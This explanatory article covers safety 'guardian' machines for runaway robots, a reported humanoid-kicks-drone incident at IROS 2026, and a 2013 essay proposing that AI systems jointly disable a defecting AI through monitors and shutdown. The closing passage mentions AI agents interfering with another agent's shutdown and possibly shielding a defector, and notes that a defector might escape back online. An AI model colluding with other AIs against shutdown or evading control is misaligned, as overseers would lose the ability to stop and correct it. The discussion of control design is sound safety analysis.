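The intervening machines can still go for the wrong robot, especially if all the robots look the same. The operator can prevent this by pausing the whole fleet, so that only the runaway is still moving. A one-minute pause loses about eight robot-hours of work, which is acceptable once every 100 days. This works less well for drones, because healthy ones in the air would keep moving until they landed.

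### Moving the danger onto bystanders

A guardian that pushes or throws a machine aside may only move the danger somewhere else. At IROS 2026, a robotics conference in Pittsburgh that ended on 1 October, a Unitree G1 humanoid wearing boxing gloves kicked a Hopcopter, a small drone that hops on a springy leg, out of the demonstration area. Neither machine was policing the other, but according to Libero, the drone followed an unpredictable path and landed in a space used by the public. The article reports no injuries or damage, and neither manufacturer had commented.

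Nobody has established why the robot kicked the drone. *Karatazo robótico lanza fuera del escenario un pequeño dron saltarín (VIDEO)* (2026), from the Russian state outlet RT en Español, reproduces a Cybernews post saying that the humanoid kicked the drone instead of walking around it. *roboti sāk karot savā starpā?*, from the Latvian news site Jauns.lv, cites the Italian newspaper La Repubblica as saying that the humanoid was demonstrating a kick and the drone strayed into its path. The gloves make this plausible. Libero adds that an operator may have ordered the kick, or the robot's balance system may have produced it.

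The people near the Hopcopter did not know a kick was coming, and a 35 kg humanoid could have done far more harm to a child's leg than to a drone built to bounce. Some people consider the incident minor because a research conference is a place for experiments and the drone's leg also serves as a bumper. They also note that another exhibitor at IROS invited visitors to kick its humanoid, though those visitors knew to expect a kick.

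Guardians can reduce this danger if they hold a machine instead of pushing it, and if their operators keep them in fenced areas where nobody is walking. Rules for public places are less developed. Libero reports that ISO 25785-1, a planned standard for humanoids and four-legged robots, is still a draft and covers only industrial sites closed to the public. No common protocol determines which robot gives way when robots from different makers share a floor.

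### Escalation between machines

Two machines that react to each other can make an encounter worse even when neither is faulty. If a guardian mistakenly blocks a robot that is working normally, the robot's speed controller may push harder, and the guardian's software may classify the pushing as a sign of a runaway and call for help. If the target is a humanoid, a shove can trigger quick steps or arm movements that keep it upright but may look like resistance. Two guardians from different companies could each identify the other as the attacker.

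Fixed limits can break this cycle. Designers can set a maximum force for each guardian and a time after which it backs away and alerts a person, whatever the target does. They can also make every robot in the fleet stop when something presses on its bumper, so that a wrongly blocked robot stops pushing. However, a guardian that backs away after ten seconds may release a real runaway. The runaway's last controller output may be full throttle, so people need to be clear of it before the guardian backs away.

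### Guardians that share their target's faults

If the guardians run the same software as the robots they watch, one bad update can cause runaways and disable the guardians at the same time. If one runaway in ten comes from a software fault that also disables the guardian, and the guardian fails in 1 per cent of the other cases, it fails in about 11 per cent of cases overall. Adding more guardians of the same kind can't bring this below 10 per cent. An attack that spreads from robot to robot, as UniPwn can, could also reach guardians with the same weakness.

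The guardian could also run out of control, and it would be dangerous because it has to be faster than its targets and at least as heavy. A 120 kg guardian moving at 3 metres per second has 540 joules of kinetic energy, compared with 200 joules for a 100 kg robot at 2 metres per second. The guardian therefore needs its own out-of-band override, which can also fail.

The usual remedy for shared faults is to design the guardian differently from its target. A remote driver could steer the guardian over a separate radio link, or simple software from another supplier could run it. In a building, the guardian can be a gate that springs shut when it loses power, confining a runaway machine to one aisle. The gate needs no software to recognise the target, and when it fails it causes a false stop rather than a missed one. But it can't pursue anything, and it could trap people during a power cut unless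 they can open it by hand.

### A proposal that AIs disable a defector

The forum essay *Environments for killing AIs* (2013) applies the idea of mutual policing to software. It describes a hypothetical group of AI systems that have agreed to limit how fast they improve themselves. If one breaks the agreement, the others form a "posse" to remove its ability to threaten them. They might cut off its computing resources or stop its programs, or make it surrender merely by showing that they could.

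The essay argues that the posse could succeed only if the environment changed first. The AIs would have to run mostly on computers that others could quickly switch off or disconnect, and a monitor would have to be able to read and understand each AI's code. Because an AI might develop too fast for the monitor to follow, the essay proposes that the others treat any AI as a defector unless it provably keeps itself open to monitoring. This rule resembles permission-to-run and has the same weakness, which is that an honest AI would be disabled by mistake if the monitor failed to understand it.

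The essay itself raises the most serious objection: the monitor would need great power over every AI it watched, and somebody would have to guard the monitor. The essay suggests that the AIs could jointly create a monitor solely to watch them, but leaves open what properties would let each AI trust it. A reader also doubted that cutting off a defector's access would be enough, because the defector might find another way back online. That doubt matters less for a robot, whose body can be in only one place, although the same software may be running in other bodies.

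A group of machines run by similar AIs might also protect a defector instead of disabling it, since AI agents have sometimes interfered with another agent's shutdown. In that case, a human operator with a separate switch would still be necessary.
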